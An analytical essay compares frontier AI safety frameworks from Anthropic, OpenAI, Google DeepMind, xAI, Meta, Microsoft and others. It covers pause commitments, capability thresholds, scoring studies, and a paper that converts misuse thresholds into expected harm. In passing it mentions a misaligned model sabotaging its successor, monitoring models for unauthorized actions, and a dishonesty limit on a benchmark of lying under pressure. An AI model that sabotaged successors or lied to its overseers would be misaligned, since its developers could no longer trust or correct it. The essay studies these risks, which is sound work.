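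Anthropic introduced the split in version 3.0 and defends it as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that a company that pauses alone removes only its own share of the risk, leaves less careful developers to set the pace, and loses the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

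The argument is stronger for some risks than for others. If a rival's model already gives novices the same weapons advice with no filters, Anthropic's filters prevent little harm. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make a misaligned Claude model any less likely to sabotage its successor inside Anthropic. The argument also assumes that rivals would continue even if Anthropic paused. A prominent company's pause might instead persuade governments to act, and Williams and Freund list the loss of that signal as a drawback of the change.

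They wrote for GovAI, an AI governance research organization, but in their own names, and their initial view was rather negative. They worried that dropping the implied promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. The promise had always had an escape clause, but Anthropic had let some people believe it was binding, and those people had lost trust in the company. The first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing toward catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to cover less careful competitors in general.

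Their view then became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic had three options:

- keep the promise and actually pause, at the cost of falling behind
- keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding
- drop the promise, explain why, and offer more transparency

They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, but they think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

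The case for candor is convincing, but candor doesn't replace the lost protection. Anthropic can disclose in a Risk Report that a model is dangerous and still continue to offer it. A regulator can therefore count only the company-plan column as a promise. The recommendations show what Anthropic believes adequate protection would require, so a regulator can use them to ask how far the company falls short.

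### Clauses about competitors

Each company also considers what its rivals do. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

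Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 40 percent. If attackers would use the rival's model instead, OpenAI might conclude that it could drop to 80 percent without adding much risk. OpenAI's model would still be classified as High, but the company could now release a version it would previously have held back. The rival's decision would in effect have raised the level of danger at which OpenAI delays a release.

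Competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. That part of the framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce how much the comparison mattered.

Anthropic's Appendix A does the opposite, adding duties when competitors are far behind or well protected. Its two duties to delay apply only to models that cross the AI research threshold. The table applies them to a hypothetical model that crosses it.

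| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Yes, until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Three competitors are close, and strong evidence shows that all are well protected | Yes, until its protection at least matches theirs |
| Three competitors are close, and one is careless | No |
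| Three competitors are close, and one reveals too little to judge | No |

The model is the same in every row. A single competitor can remove Anthropic's duty to delay by being careless, or by being careful but secretive. Under Appendix A, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

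Missing evidence has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI must keep its safeguards at full strength unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it can show that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful. Since companies know little about each other's security, this difference probably matters more than the exact wording of either clause. Williams and Freund describe the same reversal within Anthropic's policy, which used to start from strong protections and allow exceptions, and now starts from weaker ones and adds more under certain conditions.

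Google DeepMind states in version 3.0 of its framework that its protections reduce the risk to society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. This is a fair description of weight security, because a thief who fails to steal Google's weights can try a less secure company with an equally capable model. But it could also lead each company to wait for the others before paying for SL4. Anthropic's recommendation also depends on others, since it would set security according to the strongest likely attackers outside a credible safety regime. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* accordingly looks to both joint action by companies and government intervention to slow the frontier.

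### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

The actions of OpenAI and Anthropic did not neatly match what their policies suggested in spring 2026, which was that OpenAI would stop work on a Critical model and Anthropic would keep going.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI suspended some research workloads and paused some training for two weeks | No; it required a review of safeguards that weren't working |
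| August 7 | OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Partly |
| September 1 to 3 | OpenAI designated Astra Critical and released it with restrictions | The framework allowed the release if safeguards were sufficient |
| November 30 | Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model | No known requirement |
| November 30 | Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before new models help improve future ones | No |

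Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behavior) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

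The August 7 decision is harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. That is accurate but incomplete. The framework does require extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, but its table of thresholds says to halt development, and OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that failed its new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that the full halt did not yet apply, because at that point it had said only that it could not rule out Critical.

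That argument no longer applied after September 1, when OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It had already restarted the large training run on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. If those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, OpenAI had met the condition for continuing. But it has not published a general standard under that name, so outsiders can't check whether it complied.

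In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still relying on Version 2 when it released Astra. Because OpenAI had only stated an expectation, this was a missed goal rather than a broken commitment. It still mattered, because the update was the obvious place to define the missing standard.

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if it has sufficiently minimized the risk, and OpenAI concluded that it had. In a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least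 once (1 − 0.915^10).

OpenAI therefore relies on several layers of safeguards. It screens conversations, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and gave advanced cyber access first to a small group of testers. It also monitors the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behavior. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI estimated that the internal version of the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

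On September 28, nearly four weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for these practices and said full safety cases, with structured evidence that a risk is acceptable, were an aspiration. The proposal is only a goal for now, but it would add a safety check during training, where OpenAI's earlier deployment rules had left gaps.

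### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay was not a response to a particular incident.

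Twenty days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it met its AI research threshold, but the RSP did not directly force the delay. The company's planned response to that threshold consists of security research, logging, alignment tests, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports. Appendix A could require a delay, but only if Anthropic had the necessary evidence about its competitors, and the company is not known to have invoked either situation the appendix describes. Under the policy, Anthropic would also "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, which permits a delay without requiring one.

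*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones. A fixed wait has more effect as research gets faster. Suppose each model generation helps to build the next, and a generation normally takes 20 weeks. A two-week wait lengthens that cycle by 10 percent. If AI cuts the cycle to 4 weeks, the pace in OpenAI's example of a Critical speed-up, the same wait lengthens it by half, to 6 weeks. The speed-up then falls from 5 times to about 3.3. The real effect would be smaller if researchers kept making progress with older models during the wait.

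Two weeks also gives Anthropic time to examine a model before it can influence its successor, the route to sabotage described in the company's misalignment threshold. The period is useful only if Anthropic tests the model in that time and is willing to extend the period if the results are bad. Version 3.4 of the RSP has no rule requiring this.

The delay complicates both sides of the argument over the dropped promise. Williams and Freund had been less alarmed than other critics partly because they doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, even under the old policy. Anthropic has now held back a model without a known obligation to do so, although six weeks is much easier to bear than the open-ended pause it warned against. But the delay is voluntary. Anthropic could start training in January with its security unchanged, or drop the 14-day wait after one model, without breaching the RSP.

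## Extending the comparison to other developers and scoring many frameworks at once

Nine other developers had published frameworks by December 2025, and these differ from one another more than the three compared so far do. Some describe dangerous abilities in several levels, as OpenAI does. xAI set numerical limits but has since removed them. A few developers have no capability thresholds. The template still works for all of them if it allows "no threshold" as an entry.

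*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, found that published biological thresholds are typically "slight variations" on the question of whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. This suggests that there may be little to compare between developers' biological thresholds.

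The table tests that claim on four more developers. The Microsoft entry comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, and the Meta entry comes from version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The entries for G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, and Magic, which builds coding models, come from METR's December 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

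| Threshold | Person the model helps | What that person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: High | Someone with medium skill, such as a science or engineering education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| Microsoft: Critical | Someone with low skill | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat |
| Meta: first chemical and biological outcome | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical or biological work |
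| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Develop a biological weapon |
| Magic | A non-expert | Make a viable pandemic agent |

The developers' thresholds are similar, but some differences are more than slight. A model that helped an engineering graduate make a known chemical weapon would count as High under Microsoft's framework, but Magic's description would not cover it. Microsoft also considers how much a model adds to what people can already get, including from open-weight models. Its baseline therefore rises whenever someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, while OpenAI's stays fixed at what was available in 2021.

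### Meta's outcomes and Microsoft's four levels

Meta works backward from catastrophic outcomes to scenarios that could cause them. Meta rates a model High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to any of these scenarios. It rates a model Critical if continued development could do so, or if deployment would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

Under Meta's earlier version, a model reached the critical level only if it would uniquely enable a scenario, so a competitor's equally capable model could keep Meta's below that level. This can't happen under the new route through development, though uniqueness still matters in the other route.

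Version 2 also adds loss of control, which Meta's framework did not cover in December 2025. One of its scenarios is that AI research speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Unlike Anthropic's doubling threshold, this one depends on whether evaluations keep up. A company progressing at 2.5 times its old pace might stay below Meta's threshold if its tests kept up, while one progressing at 1.3 times might cross it if its tests were slow and saturated. Meta's version is closer to the actual worry, but auditors have no number to check.

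Microsoft rates each model low, medium, high or critical in three areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. It screens models with general benchmarks first and examines the strongest ones more closely. It has tracked loss of control and harmful manipulation since February 2026, but has set no levels for either.

Microsoft's levels don't match OpenAI's levels of the same name. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it gives low-skilled people meaningful help in finding and exploiting major software flaws. OpenAI would probably rate such a model no higher than High, because its Critical level requires the model to do the work itself. For AI research, Microsoft's Critical level sets a lower cost limit than Anthropic's replacement test. Models that replaced every researcher at twice the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's test, which allows up to five times the cost, but not Microsoft's,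 which requires "a fraction of human labor costs".

Microsoft rates a model Low, its lowest CBRN level, if the model "does not respond" to questions about CBRN attacks. A knowledgeable model that always refuses would wrongly fit that description. Microsoft calls the rating a pre-mitigation score and promises to draw out a model's full ability during testing, which should prevent this mistake in practice.

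Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is the closest in design to Google's. It sets Critical Capability Thresholds, which, according to METR's survey, cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, a phrase that doesn't specify what would count as appropriate.

### xAI's number beside OpenAI's description

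xAI published three approaches to biological and chemical risk in less than a year and a half.

| Version | Limit |
|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | For example, 15 percent on a virology test |
| December 30, 2025 | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
| June 30, 2026 | No published number |

The xAI (2025) draft gave reference scores beside its example limit of 15 percent. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on the test, and the best language models of January 2025 already scored 35.4 percent. A model as capable as those could have stayed under the limit only by declining questions.

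xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the December version, measured declining directly. It is worth comparing with OpenAI's High threshold even though xAI has dropped it, because a regulator who wants numbers might be tempted to revive it.

| Part | xAI: December 30, 2025 | OpenAI: High, Version 2, April 15, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | None in the limit itself | Someone creates a known biological or chemical threat |
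| Actor | Anyone who asks | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background |
| Size of help | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered | "Meaningful" |
| Baseline | None | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Safeguards | On, since the limit measures refusals | None |
| Type | Benchmark score | Capability |

Judging models by how many restricted questions they answer, as xAI's limit does, can rank them in the wrong order of danger. For example, a hypothetical Model S answers 3 of 100 restricted questions, but well enough to guide a novice through the hardest laboratory steps. Model W answers 10 of 100, but only with material from an old textbook. Under xAI's limit, the company could release Model S but would have to hold back Model W. Under OpenAI's threshold, only Model S would be classified as High.

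The average can also hide failures concentrated in one area. xAI identified critical steps in developing a weapon, including planning, evading supply controls, acquiring materials and performing laboratory methods. Suppose a test has 25 questions on each of these four steps, and a model answers four questions, all about laboratory methods. Its overall rate is 4 percent, which is under the limit, but its rate for that step is 16 percent. If an attacker needs help with laboratory methods, the 75 refusals on the other steps do little to reduce the risk. A separate limit for each step would detect this failure.

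The 1 in 20 figure also wouldn't help if someone stole the weights, because the thief could train the refusals away. The figure is far easier to check than "meaningful", but only people with access to the benchmark could check it, because xAI kept it internal. xAI had built the questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.

The limit works better as a standard for safeguards than as a sign that a model has become dangerous. xAI used it roughly that way, calling it a "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". The limit of 1 in 20 is more precise than OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. A developer could use a description like OpenAI's to decide which models need safeguards and a number like xAI's to decide whether the safeguards work.

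xAI's other limit allowed a model to be dishonest in just under half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. That measures a tendency, so it has no counterpart in a threshold based on capability, and the figure is hard to defend as a mark of safety.

Both numbers are missing from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30. The new text adds harmful manipulation as a main risk area and commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year. It refers to risk tiers but does not set them out, and it leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Dropping a poor measure does not necessarily make a model less safe, but xAI has not replaced it with anything outsiders can hold the company to.

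The company has since changed its name to SpaceXAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). No framework under the new name was known as of early December, so the June text is the one to use.

METR groups Magic with xAI because both rely heavily on benchmarks. But Magic describes its dangerous capability levels in words, calls them illustrative, and promises to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models. A comparison should therefore list a high benchmark score and a dangerous ability as separate entries for Magic.

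### NVIDIA, Cohere and risks that depend on use

NVIDIA, Cohere and the South Korean company Naver are the three developers in METR's survey without capability thresholds. NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's capabilities, its intended use and how independently it works. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, considers harms such as malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

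This makes sense for companies whose customers build many different products. The same model could produce insecure code in a programming tool and discriminate against applicants in a hiring tool, and neither danger requires the model to reach a new level of ability. The approach is less suited to rare catastrophes. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI, NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability. If a company scored each factor from 1 to 5, a very unlikely weapons attack (1 × 5) would receive the same score as an equally observable, very likely minor error (5 × 1). For this kind of framework, the comparison should record the use and the score, and enter "no threshold" for capability.

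Cohere explicitly leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature. Many frameworks give no reason for what they leave out.

### Chinese developers

The leading Chinese developers have published little that could go into the template. SaferAI's study lists 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI among the companies that promised a framework under the Seoul commitments but had not published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. As of early December 2026, none of the five was known to have published one.

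The closest Chinese counterpart comes from a research institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into green, yellow and red zones in seven risk areas. No model it tested reached red, and none reached yellow for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were yellow for persuasion. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in version 1.5, dated February 15. Applying the same thresholds to every model avoids having to match those of different companies. But the zones don't require DeepSeek or Alibaba to act when one of their models reaches yellow.

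Outside testing has the same limit. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk. Most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, so readers usually can't tell which company to ask about a given result.

Chinese companies may still act cautiously without a published threshold. In September 2026, Wagner and Lindblad (2026) noted a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. A later issue, by Wagner alone, covered version 3.0 of a national AI Safety Governance Framework from the standards committee TC260. Neither the release nor the framework is a developer's own statement of which capability would lead it to hold a model back.

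### What METR's counts support

METR's survey records which elements each of the twelve policies contained in December 2025.

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updates | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| How often to test | 9 |
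| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out full capability in tests | 7 |

The combinations are more informative than the totals, because a threshold is of limited use if the developer doesn't try hard to find out whether a model has reached it, or has no plan to stop when safeguards fall short. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had policies with thresholds, a commitment to draw out a model's full capability, and conditions for halting both deployment and development. Amazon's policy had no conditions for halting development. Magic's and xAI's had thresholds but no commitment to draw out full capability.

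The count of nine thresholds also includes xAI, whose two numerical limits applied to refusals and honesty. "Present" therefore means only that METR found something in the document that serves as a threshold.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Several groups have tried to grade the quality of frameworks' components as well as check whether they are present. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed seven criteria with grades from A to F, but did not apply them. SaferAI's study scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

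Each criterion has a checklist, with items such as whether the framework clearly states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area. Scorers could give 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent, and they gave "we may" less credit than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two more researchers checked all 780 scores for consistency, and SaferAI published the reasoning behind each one.

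| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
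| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The median score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the gap comes from companies' choices rather than a lack of known methods. The scores are also low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop theirs.

Small differences in rank mean little. Without the governance group, OpenAI would average about 33 percent and Anthropic 29, reversing the top two places. Meta and Google would tie at 23, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. SaferAI discloses a conflict of interest, having helped to write G42's framework.

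Scoring requires judgment even where a framework contains a number. The study found no measurable standard for deployment safeguards at any company, and gave a refusal rate above 99 percent as an example of such a standard. Yet xAI's limit amounts to a refusal rate above 95 percent, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) recorded that limit in November 2025. The scorers may have counted the limit as a measure of risk rather than a safeguard standard, but someone who read only the summary would not know it existed.

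The scores are also aging. They cover Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google's version 3.0, and both Meta and xAI have replaced their frameworks since.

A high score shows that a document is thorough, but not that the company keeps its commitments or sets its thresholds in the right place. SaferAI points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card despite having committed to share evaluation results. SaferAI also acknowledges that a company could score well for defining a threshold and still set it too high to catch a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on a wider range of safety practices, which helps show whether they keep their commitments but not whether their thresholds are in the right place.

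Anthropic, Google and xAI all received 21 percent for risk analysis and evaluation, the group that includes thresholds. But Anthropic's thresholds were written descriptions of dangerous abilities, Google's were estimates of added harm, and xAI's was a limit on how often its model answers. A model could cross one of these thresholds and stay below the other two.

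## Converting misuse thresholds into expected harm

If every company stated its thresholds in the same unit, a regulator could compare them without interpreting words such as "meaningful" or "severe". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola et al., July 2026) is the most developed attempt at a common unit. It converts misuse thresholds into expected harm, the average harm per year that a model would probably add. It treats AI research separately, with the floor of five times the usual pace.

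They want a common minimum because a company can now claim to meet the same safety commitments as its competitors while using weaker triggers that nobody can check. Its competitors then come under pressure to weaken their own triggers.

### How the formula works

The calculation has three steps, which the paper applies to each type of attack before adding up the results:

1. Expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success
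2. Added harm = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI
3. Harm under a release condition = added harm × exposure factor

The exposure factor for a release condition is set relative to public access through the developer's own service, which has a factor of 1. Vetted access has a factor below 1, while published weights can have a factor above 1 because anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and build the model into automated tools.

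In the paper's entry for phishing, attackers without AI make 80 million attempts a year, 10 percent succeed, and each success costs $10,000, for a total of $80 billion. A public model leads to 20 percent more attempts, or 16 million, of which 12 percent succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion.

The example omits the subtraction that the second step calls for. The paper counts only the extra attempts and ignores any improvement in the success rate of the original 80 million, although the criminals behind those can use the model too. If their success rate also rose from 10 to 12 percent, phishing would cost another $16 billion. Making the same change for all six types of attack where the paper expects AI to raise success rates would increase its total from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion.

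### The cyber calculation

Anterola and colleagues work through the case of Claude Mythos Preview. They start with the yearly cost of cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts this at about $500 billion, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, based on a review of 27 earlier estimates. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, which the table combines into three groups.

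| Type of attack | Harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common attacks, such as phishing and ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | 10–20% | 12–30% | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18 billion |
| Elite attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure | $90 billion | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $0.25 billion |
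| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

Almost three quarters of the added harm comes from common attacks that need little skill. The total assumes public access, and the paper's exposure factors give very different results for other release conditions.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
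| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The paper sets the limit at $1 billion in damage, a figure from California's Senate Bill 53. To stay below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent (1 ÷ 67.9) of what it would be with public access.

The paper calculates exposure by multiplying the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's ability they can use, their speed relative to normal and the share of them that monitoring misses. It then adds a figure for leaks, such as stolen weights. Suppose 10 percent of attackers get access, each can use half the model's ability at half the normal speed, and monitoring misses 40 percent of them. Exposure before leaks is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1 percent. If leaks add half a percentage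 point, the total is 1.5 percent and the company has reached the limit.

The target also changes with the cost of cybercrime, because the added harm is a fixed share of it.

| Yearly cost of cybercrime | Added harm under public access | Exposure needed to stay under $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
| $500 billion | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.74% |

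A company that cut exposure to 3 percent would meet the target in the first row and miss it in the other two. The range across the three rows reflects uncertainty about only one input.

### How much the inputs can bear

The other inputs are the authors' estimates, which they say are for illustration and should not guide release decisions without independent checks. The exposure factors have no source. The paper finds that vetted access would keep Mythos Preview under the limit, but the model would exceed it if vetting let through just over three times the assumed exposure. The authors therefore treat the 1.5 percent as a target for auditors to test, and don't claim that any existing vetting program meets it.

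They also chose the figures for the ten types of attack to total $500 billion. As a result, the table implies slightly more than one national-scale attack a year, each costing $10 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues give $10 billion as a high estimate for WannaCry, the 2017 computer worm, and attacks of that size have happened much less often than once a year. Lowering that entry would mean raising another to keep the total the same.

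About $100 billion of the original estimate is spending on defense, but the table attributes the full $500 billion to successful attacks. Leaving that spending out would lower the added harm to about $54 billion and relax the exposure target to 1.8 percent.

The 60 percent success rate against large companies comes from Mythos Preview's six complete takeovers in ten attempts on The Last Ones (TLO). TLO has no active defenders, so it is doubtful that this rate would hold against real companies. The paper also estimates the rate by multiplying the chances of completing each phase of an attack, which gives 8.4 percent. It does not reconcile the two estimates.

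The choice makes little difference to the total, which would still be about $52 billion at the lower rate. Even a model that never completed TLO would add $49.9 billion by this calculation, because the estimates for common attacks don't depend on the test. Its exposure target would be 2 percent, barely looser than the one for Mythos Preview. Since the main purpose of a threshold is to separate dangerous models from less dangerous ones, the dollar figure is a poor basis for one.

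The paper also assumes that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI prevented half the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain, so the conclusion about public access would still hold. However, the paper warns that fully automated attackers could raise the total by making far more attempts than the table allows for.

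A smaller calculation is easier to check. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) considers ten ransomware groups that each make 200 attacks a year. If 6.4 percent succeed and each success causes $0.8 million in harm, the total is about $102 million. The study then calculates that each gang member would bring in about $210,000 a year before costs, and compares the result with typical salaries and with the $813 million in ransoms that victims paid worldwide in 2024. Such checks can reveal an input that is badly wrong, but they can't prove that the inputs are right.

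### A yearly total and a limit for one incident

The $67.9 billion is a yearly total across many attacks, while the $1 billion in the California law applies to a single incident. The authors acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough reference point. Applying the $1 billion to a yearly total leads to the opposite conclusion about the same model from applying it to a single incident.

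Of the paper's ten attack types, only disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise cost more than $1 billion per successful attack on average. The paper's inputs imply that public access to Mythos Preview would add about 0.0026 successful attacks of these two types per year, or one every 380 years. Costs vary around the average, so other attacks could sometimes exceed $1 billion too. Still, the model would hardly change the risk that the law describes, even though it exceeds the yearly limit 68 times over.

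Yearly totals do matter. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that companies' frameworks typically focus on single large events, while cybercrime causes harm through many small ones. But a yearly limit needs its own justification, and $1 billion is only 0.2 percent of the existing cost of cybercrime. A popular messaging app or payment service might add that much by giving criminals another way to reach victims. If society instead tolerated a 5 percent increase, or $25 billion, the exposure target would be about 37 percent, and Mythos Preview would need much weaker restrictions.

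No calculation can settle which limit is right. Jackson and colleagues, who favor quantitative thresholds, say that defining intolerable risk is a societal challenge, not a statistical one. They add that AI cyber risk is mostly involuntary, since the people exposed to it rarely decide how much to accept.

### The proposed floor

Anterola and colleagues base their floor on performance on TLO, not on the dollar figure. A model would reach the floor, and need stronger safeguards, once its rate of completing all 32 steps of TLO was distinguishable from zero. Testers would have to fix the software setup and the number of attempts in advance, and limit each attempt to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

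The token limit matters because models do better with more tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, and a well-funded attacker could pay for the extra tokens.

The paper proposes "any completion" of TLO as the floor, rather than a cutoff such as 5 percent, because no model completed TLO before 2026 and any other number would need justifying. In April, the floor would have applied to both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, even though Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The paper also sketches higher levels for models that find software flaws on their own and models that break into hardened targets. TLO is too weakly defended to test whether a model can break into hardened targets. Zero Energy, the harder network the AI Security Institute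 reported on in December, would be a better starting point.

**Why the statistical rule fails.** To keep one lucky run from deciding the result, the authors require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval to be above zero. This interval, also called the exact interval, gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably consistent with the test results. With no successes, its lower end is zero. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end of the usual 95 percent interval is about 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent. A model with that true success rate would have a 2.5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts:

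1 − (1 − 0.0025)^10 ≈ 0.025

One success, even in a thousand attempts, puts the lower end above zero. The rule is therefore the same as "at least one completion" and gives none of the intended protection.

The table compares it with a stricter rule that requires the lower end to be above 5 percent, which takes at least three completions in ten attempts.

| Model's true success rate | Chance of reaching the proposed floor | Chance of reaching the stricter floor |
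|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% |
| 60% | Over 99% | 99% |

Under the proposed rule, two labs testing the same model, with a true success rate of 5 percent, would reach different verdicts almost half the time. The model's chance of reaching the floor also rises with more testing, from 40 percent with ten attempts to 92 percent with 50, so a company that chose its own number of attempts would have a reason to keep that number low.

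The stricter rule protects against lucky successes but would miss a model with a 20 percent success rate about two times in three. It would also have given an awkward result for GPT-5.5, which completed TLO in two of ten attempts according to the OpenAI figure in the paper and in three according to the AI Security Institute. More attempts would reduce these errors, but the paper would still have to defend the 5 percent cutoff, which it was trying to avoid.

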